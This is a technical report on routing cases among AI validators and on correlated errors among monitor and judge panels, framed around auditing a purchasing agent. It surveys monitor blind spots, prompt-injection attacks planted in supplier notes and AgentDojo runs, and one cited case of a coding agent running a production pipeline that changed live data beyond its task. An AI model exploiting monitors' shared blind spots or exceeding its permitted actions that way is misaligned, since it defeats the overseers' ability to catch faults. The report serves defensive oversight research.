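*SafeRoute* (2025) trains a separate classifier to find the cases on which a small content filter is wrong and a larger one is right. The small filter has an F1 score of 0.670 and the large one 0.709. Because the large filter makes some mistakes that the small one doesn't, a perfect router would score significantly higher than either while calling the large filter on only a small share of cases. This is an upper bound, since a real router has to predict which cases are hard.

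Guessing where to send a case can be difficult even with good training data. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) uses programs to judge answers and passes some cases to a language model. For comparison, it also trains a previously published router on the true labels to predict which cases the programs will get wrong. That router barely does better than choosing at random. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) routes between two modes of a model, with and without long reasoning, and trains its router to handle cases unlike the training data. It reports that this router balances accuracy and cost better than other routers on such cases.

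For the purchasing agent, the first stage that takes the least compute is ordinary code. If the order, receipt and invoice agree and the invoice has no note, the payment can skip the validator that reads documents. Otherwise, the code sends it to that validator.

### A router that keeps learning

The routers so far stay the same until someone changes or retrains them. BayesianRouter, from *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025), updates itself while it works. It is used to train models rather than to audit agents. For each pair of answers, it chooses one of four reward models to decide which is better, and the model in training learns from that decision to write better answers.

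The method has two phases. Before routing begins, Wu and Lu run all four reward models on 50,402 pairs of answers that people have already compared, and record which reward models agree with the people. The router turns each pair of answers into a list of numbers, h, and learns another list, w, for each reward model. Its score for a reward model is the product

score = h · w,

which should be high when that reward model is likely to be right. The training concentrates on pairs where one reward model was right and another wrong. If their scores are s1 and s2, the loss is −log sigmoid(s1 − s2), which falls as the router ranks the right one further above the wrong one.

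In the second phase, the router represents each w with a normal distribution. The mean, μ, starts at the value learned in the first phase, and the spread, Σ, measures the remaining uncertainty. For each new pair, the router draws a random w for every reward model from its distribution, calculates the scores and picks the model with the highest score. Under this procedure, called Thompson sampling, a reward model with an uncertain score is sometimes picked because of a high draw, so the router keeps trying it instead of settling too early on another model.

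After the chosen reward model has given its verdict, the router receives a reward, r, and updates that model's distribution:

Σ_new = (Σ⁻¹ + h hᵀ / σ²)⁻¹

μ_new = Σ_new (Σ⁻¹ μ + r h / σ²)

Here σ² is how noisy the rewards are. Each reward makes the distribution narrower and moves its mean towards the latest result.

Suppose a company used the same method for two validators, and h were the single number 1. Validator A has a mean of 0.6 and validator B a mean of 0.5, both with a variance of 0.04. The router draws 0.55 for A and 0.70 for B, so it picks B even though A has the higher mean. If B then receives a reward of 0.8 and σ² is also 0.04, B's variance falls to 1 / (25 + 25) = 0.02, and its mean rises to 0.02 × (25 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.8) = 0.65. B's mean is now higher than A's, so the router is more likely to pick B than A for similar cases.

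On AlpacaEval-2, a test of following instructions, the model trained with BayesianRouter scored 63.2, compared with 61.9 for the best single reward model and 60.8 for a majority vote of all four. Wu and Lu also measured how often the router from the first phase chose a reward model that gave the right verdict. They used only cases that at least one of the four got right, so a perfect router would score 100%. On data similar to the training data, the router scored 90.3% and the best single reward model 81.4%. On unfamiliar data, the router's advantage nearly disappeared, with scores of 87.9% and 87.7%. Learning during use raised the router's score there only slightly, to 88.2%.

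The second phase would be hard to transfer to auditing. The router needs a reward after every verdict, but a company usually finds out whether a validator was right only if a person investigates, which may never happen for cases that nobody flagged. BayesianRouter avoids this problem by using a substitute reward, which is high when the model in training already leans towards the answer that the reward model chose. A similar substitute in an audit would favour validators that agree with the agent.

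### How accurate does the router have to be?

Suppose each specialist catches 95% of faults in its own area and 40% of faults elsewhere, and a general monitor catches 85% of all faults at the same false-positive rate. If the router sends a share q of the faulty cases to the right specialist, the specialists catch

0.95q + 0.40(1 − q).

Setting this equal to 0.85 gives q = 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%. Below that, the company would catch more faults with the general monitor. In general, if s is the specialist's detection rate in its own area, o its rate elsewhere and g the general monitor's rate, the break-even point is

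q = (g − o) / (s − o).

The next table keeps s at 95% and varies the other two.

| General monitor catches | Specialist catches outside its area | Router must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 40% | 82% of the time |
| 85% | 70% | 60% |
| 85% | 10% | 88% |
| 75% | 40% | 64% |
| 92% | 40% | 95% |

Routing cases to specialists has to perform much better to be worthwhile as the general monitor improves, so a company may need to recalculate whether it helps whenever a new general model comes out. Routing mistakes do much less harm when specialists still do fairly well outside their own areas.

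A router should be judged by its accuracy on faulty cases. Only 2% of the payments in the example are faulty, so a router could send 95% of all payments to the right validator and still misroute every faulty one. Faulty cases may also be harder to route, since a planted instruction can make a document look like a different kind of document.

A router above the break-even point may still bring only a small gain. One that is right 90% of the time raises the detection rate to 89.5%, 4.5 points above the general monitor's. That may not be worth the trouble of maintaining a router and several validators unless the specialists are also much cheaper. In that case, the company might accept a router below the break-even point and miss a few more faults.

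The router can also send a case to more than one specialist. If its top two choices include the right specialist 95% of the time, and the specialists' errors are independent, the pair would catch about 95% of faults but raise about twice as many false alarms as one specialist. Some cases need two specialists anyway. In the data that Mo and colleagues used, 35% of the unsafe examples contained more than one kind of violation.

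### Deciding which judges are worth calling

The break-even calculation assumes that the company knows what each validator is good at. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) proposes a way to learn this from a set of labelled cases. Its judges are language models that assess answers. Most are general models given instructions, and none of the tests involves auditing an agent.

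The method measures how much a judge adds to the judges the company already uses. Let Y be the true label of a case, for example 1 for faulty and 0 for harmless, and let S be the current panel. For each combination of verdicts the panel can give, the best prediction of Y is its average over the cases with that combination. The panel's risk, R(S), is the average squared difference between this prediction and the truth. The conditional gain of adding judge j is

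g(j | S) = R(S) − R(S with j added).

Suppose 60% of the payments that one judge flags are faulty. The best prediction for a flagged payment is 0.6, and the risk among flagged payments is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A new judge splits the flagged payments into two equal groups, one with 90% faulty payments and the other with 30%. The risk falls to the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15, so the new judge has a gain of 0.09 on these payments. A judge that always repeated the existing verdict would have a gain of zero, however accurate it was.

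Zhu and colleagues use this gain to give each judge a role. A copy adds almost nothing to the current panel, so the company drops it. A complement adds information across all cases, so the company calls it every time. A specialist adds enough to justify its cost only on a subset of cases, so a router calls it only for those cases. The roles depend on the rest of the panel, so a useful judge can become a copy after the company adds another judge.

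To build a panel, the researchers run every judge once on the labelled cases. They add the judge with the largest gain, after subtracting a penalty for its cost, and repeat until no remaining judge's net gain exceeds a threshold, normally 0.005. Then they do the same within each slice to find specialists. They fit the predictions on one set of cases, estimate the gains on a second, and measure the final results on a third.

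The system must be able to determine whether a case belongs to a slice before it calls the specialist. For the purchasing agent, "payments with a supplier's note" is a valid slice because code can check for a note, but "payments with a misleading note" isn't, because judging whether the note misleads is the specialist's job. People can still use labels like the second one to analyse past results. If another model has to assign cases to slices, the company must count the cost of calling that model.

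| Benchmark | What the judges assess | Best single judge | All judges | Chosen plan | Average calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Which of two answers follows the instructions better | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| JailbreakBench | Whether a reply is unsafe | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 |
| Arena100K | Which of two answers people prefer | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |
| MATH-500 | Whether a mathematical answer is right | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |

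Routing helped most on LLMBar, which has one set of natural examples and several sets designed to mislead judges in different ways. The plan often called different specialists for different sets. But some of the five-point gain over the best single judge comes simply from using several judges. Among panels of a similar size built without roles or slices, the best had a risk of 0.197, compared with 0.188 for the routed plan and 0.218 for the single judge. That panel also made fewer calls, 2.5 on average.

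JailbreakBench allows a more direct comparison. Its slices depend on the verdict of an existing safety classifier. Accuracy was 82.6% without routing and 85.3% with it. The dataset has only 300 cases, and the confidence intervals for the two plans' risks overlap, so this is weak evidence for routing.

The method used only one judge on Arena100K and on SummEval, a test of grading summaries, because adding a second wasn't worthwhile. On SummEval, using all seven judges raised the risk from 0.045 to 0.060. On MATH-500, the full panel was more accurate than the chosen plan, so a company that cared more about accuracy than cost would call every judge.

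Zhu and colleagues also tested the method with redundant judges by adding four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar panel. The plan didn't use the copies, and its results didn't change. A voting method that called every judge cost more to run, and it became less accurate because the copied judge now had five votes.

The routes were less reliable. Across ten random splits of the data, even the most frequently chosen combinations of judge and slice on LLMBar appeared in only five or six plans. When the researchers built the plan from half of the labelled cases, only about a quarter of the calls in the two plans matched, although accuracy hardly changed. A stricter threshold cut the average number of calls on LLMBar from 3.5 to 2.0 and raised accuracy to 74.4%, which suggests that some of the extra calls were responses to noise. A company that found a promising specialist this way would need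 more labelled cases before relying on it.

### Validators that fail on the same cases

A router can only choose between its validators' verdicts. Suppose validator A catches 85 of 100 faults and validator B catches 60. If all 60 are among A's 85, even a perfect router catches only 85, and any routing mistake can lower that number. If B catches 10 faults that A misses, a perfect router catches 95. Routing can therefore improve on A alone only if B catches faults that A misses, and B's overall detection rate doesn't show whether it does.

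This condition wasn't met in a small experiment from May 2026, which used 130 runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for agents that handle email, bookings and similar tasks. The router sent obvious attacks to a monitor that read the agent's tool calls, and subtle ones to a monitor that read its reasoning.

| System | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Action monitor alone | 0.799 |
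| Reasoning monitor alone | 0.998 |
| Trained router | 0.984 |
| Router with perfect labels for subtle and obvious attacks | 0.984 |
| Fixed mixture of both scores | 0.988 |

The reasoning monitor did better on all 42 subtle attacks and 20 of the 28 obvious ones, and tied on the other eight. The labels perfectly separated subtle attacks from obvious ones, but the action monitor wasn't the better choice for any type of attack, so a more accurate router couldn't have helped.

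With only 130 runs, a difference of 0.014 could be chance. The agents also wrote out the planted instructions in their reasoning, which made the reasoning monitor's task easy. The result might reverse with a model that hid them. The experiment is still a useful warning, because the division between subtle and obvious attacks sounds sensible and someone could easily build a router around it without checking.

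In *RouteAudit*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested routing more thoroughly, using answer checkers on school mathematics problems. They trained 480 routers of six types to choose between two or three checkers. After subtracting the cost of each call, none of the routers did better than the best fixed choice. In most of the set-ups, one well-chosen checker matched the whole set with a half to two-thirds fewer calls. The checkers' errors overlapped heavily, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.88 in the measured pairs (see the next section). Even perfect routing, based on advance knowledge of which checkers would lead to the right answer, would have gained only 1.1 to 1.7 points.

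This result also suggests that the fair way to test whether a router saves money is to compare it with the best fixed selection of validators. If a company compares its router only with calling every validator, the saving may come from dropping validators it never needed. Some of the older routers that Hu and colleagues examined made fewer calls than the full set, but their answers were between 3.8 and 17.1 points less accurate.

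The study has its own limits. All the checkers read the same stored answers, some shared the same model weights, and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters. With 1,319 test problems, the statistical test had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true three-point gain. The study also didn't include checkers that work in very different ways, such as a program that runs the calculation alongside a model that reads the argument.

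Routing helps only if validators fail on different cases, but even then it may not help much. Research on routing questions among language models shows that such differences can be hard to exploit. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods with 33 models on 21 datasets, and found that several recent methods, including commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores, which were 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router, and 91.6 for a perfect router. The models fail on different questions, but the routers often couldn't predict which model would be right on a given one. Part of the gap may be impossible to close, because with 33 models, one will sometimes be right by luck.

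Before building a router, a company can check for both problems by running all the validators on cases it has already labelled and counting the faults that the best validator misses but another catches. If there are very few, it can drop the weaker validators. If there are many, it can look for a feature that distinguishes those cases and that the system knows beforehand, such as the presence of a payment script or a supplier's note. A fixed rule may then be enough. If the company finds no such feature, a trained router would have to find a pattern that the company couldn't, and the results so far give little reason to expect that it will.

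## How independent is a validator of the agent and of other validators?

Routing between validators or having them vote gains nothing if they all fail on the same cases. Even when one validator checks one agent, the check is less useful if both make the same mistakes.

### The chance that both miss

Let pA be the probability that the agent overlooks a fault in its own work, and pB the probability that the validator overlooks it. The probability that both do is

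P(both miss) = pA pB + r √(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB)).

Here r is the correlation between two models' misses. To calculate it, researchers mark each case 1 if a model got it wrong and 0 if it got it right, then correlate the two models' marks. An r of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and an r of 1 means that both models miss the same faults.

Suppose the agent and the validator each miss 10% of faults, which makes the square root 0.09. If r is 0, 1% of faults get past both. If r is 0.44, the share is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%. Out of 1,000 faults, the agent overlooks 100. An independent validator catches 90 of those, but the correlated one catches only about 50. Both validators detect 90% of all 1,000 faults, so the company can't use that rate to tell which kind it has.

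Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the figure of 0.44 from a panel of nine language models that classified pairs of sentences. They warn that the correlation may differ in audits.

Even when the correlation between two validators' misses is well below 1, one validator can fail to catch any of the faults the other misses. If validator A misses 10% of faults and validator B misses 30%, the correlation can't be higher than about 0.51, and at that value B misses everything that A misses. The correlations of 0.57 to 0.88 that Hu and colleagues measured between answer checkers therefore leave little room for one checker to correct another.

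Overlapping errors do have the advantage of producing fewer false alarms in total. If two validators each wrongly flag 5% of harmless payments, together they flag 9.75% when their errors are independent, but only about 7.7% when r is 0.44, because many of their false alarms fall on the same payments. Calculations that assume independence overstate both the extra faults a second validator catches and the extra false alarms it raises.

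### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers had the same problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

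Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program without discussing it with each other. Researchers then ran every version on a million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right output more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed in 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. One pair of versions, from different universities, failed together 325 times, when about two shared failures would be expected from their individual failure rates.

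Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. The program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. About half of all the faults appeared in at least two programs.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If so, the faults that remain after a company has tested its purchasing agent may be the ones that a validator is also likely to miss.

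The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Language models probably have more in common than those programmers did, since developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes start from the same weights.

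### How many votes is a panel worth?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much errors overlapped among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human answer.

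To express the overlap as a number of votes, Kohli uses a formula from survey sampling. The average of n independent judges varies less from case to case as n grows, but when the judges' errors overlap, it varies more than it should. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would vary by the same amount:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is now the average correlation over all pairs of judges. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Five of them were already worth 1.96. However many similar judges someone added, the total could never exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6.

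All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

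More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. One method estimated each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, and another weighted the judges by their known accuracy. Across four datasets, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that gave less weight to overlapping judges closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which left 1.94 effective votes.

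Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some "errors" are just unusual readings, but this can't explain most of the overlap. On the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Panels of ten people that Kohli simulated from the human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

A panel at Amazon did better than Kohli's with a similar correlation between judges. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) created 21 judges by giving seven models three prompts each. For 12,726 products, each judge read the description and decided whether it supported a stated fact, such as the colour or the material. The average correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority vote did better than any single judge. The table compares the two panels.

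| Task | Judges | Average r | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Facts about products | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.2% | 92.1% |

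The number of effective votes doesn't determine whether a panel beats its best member. Part of the Amazon panel's three-point lead may come from how the team chose the correct answers. For 88.9% of the products, the team accepted the original label because the panel's majority agreed with it, so the panel couldn't be marked wrong on those. An expert checked 400 of these labels and found 12 wrong. Correcting for such errors would lower the panel's accuracy by about two points and might raise the best judge's.

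The Amazon study also found that using a different model makes a judge more independent than rewording the prompt does. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. Choosing models from different companies helps less reliably. In Kohli's panel, models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones (about 0.44 compared with 0.39), and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies.

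### What overlap does to a vote on payments

In the purchasing example, suppose three validators each catch 80% of faulty payments and all three must approve each payment. If the validators were independent, they would stop 99% of faulty payments. If the misses of each pair had a correlation of 0.4, they would stop about 91% to 93%.

The exact figure depends on why the validators' errors overlap. If they overlap because of a few faults that fool every validator, such as a supplier's note that fools all language models, about 9% of faulty payments get through all three. If faults range gradually from easy to hard to catch, about 7% do.

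The way validators' misses overlap matters more in larger panels. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with a pairwise correlation (r) of about 0.44. In a model where some faults fool everyone, all nine members of a panel miss the same 4.6% of faults, and adding a tenth member barely helps. In a model where difficulty varies gradually, all nine miss only 0.9%, and each new member still lowers that figure a little. Both models fit the same pairwise correlation, so a company can't choose between them by comparing validators two at a time and has to count how often three or more miss the same fault.

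### Panels that read agents' work

These measurements come from tests on short texts. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes a test that is closer to an audit. Apollo, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a language model to insert faults, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions, into real coding-agent sessions. Sixteen general-purpose models were given instructions and rated the severity of the fault in each of 2,904 trajectories from 1 to 10.

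Models from the same company often made many of the same errors. The correlation between errors reached 0.78 for some of Anthropic's Claude models and 0.76 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Google's Gemini models did not show this pattern. The best panels of two or three models always included models from different companies.

In one session, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but rated it 2, because the fix was correct and nothing had broken. Two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, rated it 5, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 rated it 7. A second Claude model might well underrate the violation for the same reasons as the first.

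Averaging several models' ratings beat averaging repeated ratings from one model, because repetition removes random variation but not the model's bias. However, the best trio's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the reference ratings, only slightly above the best single model's 0.90. Apollo Research also picked the trio using the same data it used to score it, which inflates the result. The reference ratings themselves came from a group of language models, so a judge that shares their biases looks more accurate than it is.

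Those monitors differed mainly in who made them. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, instead built 12 monitors from a single base model, GPT-4.1-mini, using different instructions for some and extra training for others. The monitors checked code that agents had written.

The best trio of different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three identical monitors did, and it also performed strongly on a separate dataset. Every top-performing panel included at least one trained monitor, and the trained monitors kept their advantage on kinds of misbehaviour that weren't in their training. The best panels combined monitors that were individually accurate and only weakly correlated with each other.

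Of the evidence on independence, this study most directly addresses what separate training adds. It shows that monitors with the same base model can make different mistakes, and that training can bring out abilities that instructions alone don't. All 12 monitors came from one model, so the study can't show whether mixing base models would have helped more.

### Specialised judges with familiar mistakes

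Training a model for judging doesn't always make its errors different from other models' errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two models built only to pick a verdict from a fixed list and return its probability, without writing any text. The two were Jev, from the company TypeSafe, and Perplexity's Decider, a further-trained version of an open Qwen model. The study compared them with three general models on 5,003 judgments about essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. None of the tests involved agents.

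Models that answer immediately and models that reason first can fail on the same cases. On the errors Jev made with the most confidence, the general models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and about 48%.

As a result, passing the specialised model's uncertain cases to a general model added little accuracy. Even with the best threshold, chosen using the correct answers, this combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. It saved money, since the general models cost between 16 and 357 times as much to run as the specialised model.

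Some of these shared errors may be disagreements with the human graders rather than mistakes. On most of the sets with graded scales, Jev and the general models gave lower marks than people did, which could happen if the graders followed unwritten conventions. In one set of essays, almost half of the average human grades fell exactly between two levels and were rounded up. A company could have the same problem if its accountants routinely accept small price differences that the written policy forbids. Every validator trained on the policy would then flag the same harmless payments.

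The two studies of trained judges can both be right, since monitors whose errors mostly overlap can still each catch a few faults that the others miss. But given both results, a company can't assume that a trained validator will complement a general monitor.

### Different evidence

Another source of evidence may still help when adding more models helps little. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven language models judge whether each of 3,241 programs was correct. The majority vote was right 82.4% of the time. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the program on 20% of its tests.

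Replacing one judge did not measurably change the effective number of votes, which fell by 0.04, within the margin of error. But when the replaced judge was chosen at random, accuracy rose by 1.8 points. One vote can change a majority decision only when the judges are split four to three, which happened in 16% of cases. Accuracy rose by 11 points in those cases and did not change in the rest. The effective number of votes is an average over all cases, so a large benefit in a few of them can leave it almost unchanged.

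One of the programs used a short, correct formula to count the whole numbers with a given number of digits that start or end with 1. Four of the seven judges rejected the program, one of them after working out a different formula that was wrong. Running the program settled the question, because test results don't depend on how plausible an argument sounds.

The best version of the rule always replaced a judge on the majority side, and reached 85.6%. Using the tests alone reached 87.6%. This comparison favours the tests because they were taken from the full set that defined which programs were correct, so they could never reject a correct program. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to panels that check facts without looking anything up. If the risk is high that the judges have all missed the same false claim, it checks their approval against sources.

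For the purchasing agent, code that compares payments with the bank's records could serve the same purpose. If the validators disagree about whether an invoice is a duplicate, the bank's records are probably better evidence than another model's opinion.

### Grading the independence of an audit

A validator can run on an unrelated model and still not be independent, for instance if the team that built the agent can overrule it. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, which technical components it shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence.

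| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model family and version, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote the report itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the provider, who hold the logs |
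| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before the record is signed and witnessed |
| 3 | A regulator or other third party with a right of access | No trained component, and code repeats the key checks | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weak point. An audit would get a 0 if a regulator ran the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events. If a supplier won't disclose which model a validator is built on, the validator's grade for shared components is at most 1. If the purchasing company's own staff ran Gleipnir on ordinary logs, the audit would get at most a 1, whatever model the agent used.

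Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the method with a purchasing agent that may already have overlooked a fault. The table shows the probability that different audits would find and report three such faults: an instruction planted in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, and a log that an operator has rewritten.

| Audit | Grades | Planted instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log |
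|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent's model family, witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% |
| Internal team, different models and code, secure records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Outside firm, different models and code, secure records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The two researchers calculated these percentages from assumptions they chose, without auditing a real agent. For the 5.9%, they assumed that 90% of the misses by an auditor from the agent's model family have the same cause as the agent's own misses. This leaves a 9.9% chance that the auditor catches what the agent missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports only 60% of what it finds, which lowers the 9.9% to 5.9%. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% for the outside firm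 drops to 45.8% if the code checks don't make planted instructions any easier to catch.

The ranking of the audits is more informative than the numbers. In this model, an internal team that switches to unrelated models and secure records is far better at finding planted instructions than an outside firm that uses the agent's model. But that result also follows from the assumption that a shared model family causes most shared errors, and Kohli's data on models from the same company don't clearly support that assumption.

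Taking the lowest grade is also a crude rule. An audit with grades of 1, 3 and 3 gets an overall grade of 1, while one with three 2s gets a 2. Yet in the model, the audit with the lower overall grade has a 51.6% chance of catching the fault it handles worst, compared with 45.8% for the other. Other audits with an overall grade of 1 have no chance of catching some faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require the report to state all three grades, so that a buyer can see where the weakness is.

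A buyer would often struggle to assign the grades from public information. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation and governance texts. They counted a checker as clearly independent if it was separate from the component that acted or used meaningfully different evidence. Only 4 documents clearly described such a checker, while 36 did so in part and 20 left it unclear. In contrast, 40 clearly described the tools the agent could use.

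One person assigned the ratings, and the documents weren't a representative sample. The systems they describe may also have independent validators that the documents don't mention, so the result is stronger evidence about disclosure than about practice. A company choosing a validator can use Shi and DiFranzo's list of what such documents should state as a set of questions: who or what does the checking, what evidence it receives, how that evidence differs from what the agent relied on, and what happens when the check fails.

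### What separate training secures

A separately trained validator avoids the problems of self-review, but it may still make the same mistakes as the agent or other validators, depending on what it shares with them.

Validators trained from the same base model can still make different errors, as the 12 monitors built from GPT-4.1-mini did. How much training changes a validator's errors probably depends on how much the validator learned from it. Gleipnir 27B was already a good monitor before its training, so most of its ability comes from the base Qwen model, and many of its blind spots probably do too. It would be a poor choice to audit an agent that runs on the same Qwen model, at least without a second check.

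Validators with different base models can still make the same errors if they share a teacher, because each inherits some of that teacher's mistakes. If the purchasing agent itself ran on Kimi K3, which taught Gleipnir what counts as harmful, the validator might accept the same faulty justifications as the agent. Using Gleipnir 4B alongside Gleipnir 27B would add little independence, because the two share a teacher, a model family and their training data.

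Validators that share data or definitions can miss the same faults even when they differ in every other way. Gleipnir's specification treats honest mistakes as harmless, so if a company trained a second validator on an unrelated model with the same specification, both validators would pass the script that pays twice after a time-out. Using independent models also doesn't help if they all read the same incomplete record.

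To measure how often a validator misses the same faults as the agent, the company can test it on faults that the agent let through, instead of faults that someone inserted. This takes little data. In the example at the start of this section, an independent validator would catch about 18 of 20 such faults and the correlated one about 10, a difference large enough to see. Comparing two validators takes more data. If each misses 10% of faults, then out of 20 faults both would miss an average of 0.2 if they were independent and 1 if their correlation were 0.44, which is too small a difference to detect. With 200 faults, the averages are 2 and 10.

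## What goes unchecked when validators are specialised?

Validators that make different mistakes can still all miss a fault if none of them looks for it. A coverage gap is a kind of fault, or a part of the agent's activity, that no validator in the system examines competently. The table sorts these gaps by cause, with an example of each from the purchasing agent.

| Cause | Example | Does a single general monitor have the same gap? |
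|---|---|---|
| Nobody assigned the fault to a validator | The agent gives a supplier temporary access to the order system and never removes it | Often, depending on its instructions |
| The case went to the wrong validator | A contract contains a payment schedule, but the router sends it only to the law validator | No, because it has no router |
| The fault shows only when several domains are read together | The agent copies a new bank account from a supplier's note into the supplier file, and the payment script uses it | Less often, if it reads everything |
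| Every step passes but the whole run doesn't | Three payments each fall just under the manager's limit | Less often in short runs, but yes in long ones |
| The record is incomplete | The software saved only the first page of a delivery receipt | Yes |
| No validator runs | The company tests a new version of the agent with the validators switched off | Yes |

### Faults that nobody assigned

Validators usually look for things that an agent did wrong, so they can easily overlook what it failed to do. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a safety step that an agent should have taken but didn't. In one of their examples, a coding agent had to add a "remember me" option to the log-in page of a backup program. It took no forbidden actions, and it stopped after the tests passed. But it never added the check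 that makes the server reject expired sessions, so an old log-in kept working.

One estimate of how common this is comes from SusVibes, a benchmark that tests separately whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure. Among the GLM-5.3 runs that produced working code, 80.8% failed the security tests. The agent left out a required step in 56.9% of the working runs and did something forbidden in 30.0%, with some runs having both problems. A validator that caught every forbidden action but no omissions would still have passed unsafe code in at least 50.8% of the working runs. Another model assigned the labels for omissions and forbidden actions. Missing checks may also be more common in security-sensitive code than in purchasing.

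Feng and colleagues then built a test from 240 real runs, half of which had missing steps, and two software engineers corrected the labels. The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49% of the missing steps. Models did worse when the need for a step arose early in the run, and when several steps were missing. A guard model that the researchers trained on 40,000 synthetic examples found 57.5%. So neither a capable general monitor nor a specialist trained for the task found missing steps reliably on this test. The specialist's lead may be inflated, because GPT-5.6 Sol both planned its training examples and drafted the labels for the test.

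General monitors can miss obvious faults when their instructions don't mention them. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine general models whether an assistant had leaked another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case. The models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases passed), where guessing gives 50%. When Xu added one sentence asking whether the value was the right type for the field, the average for the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

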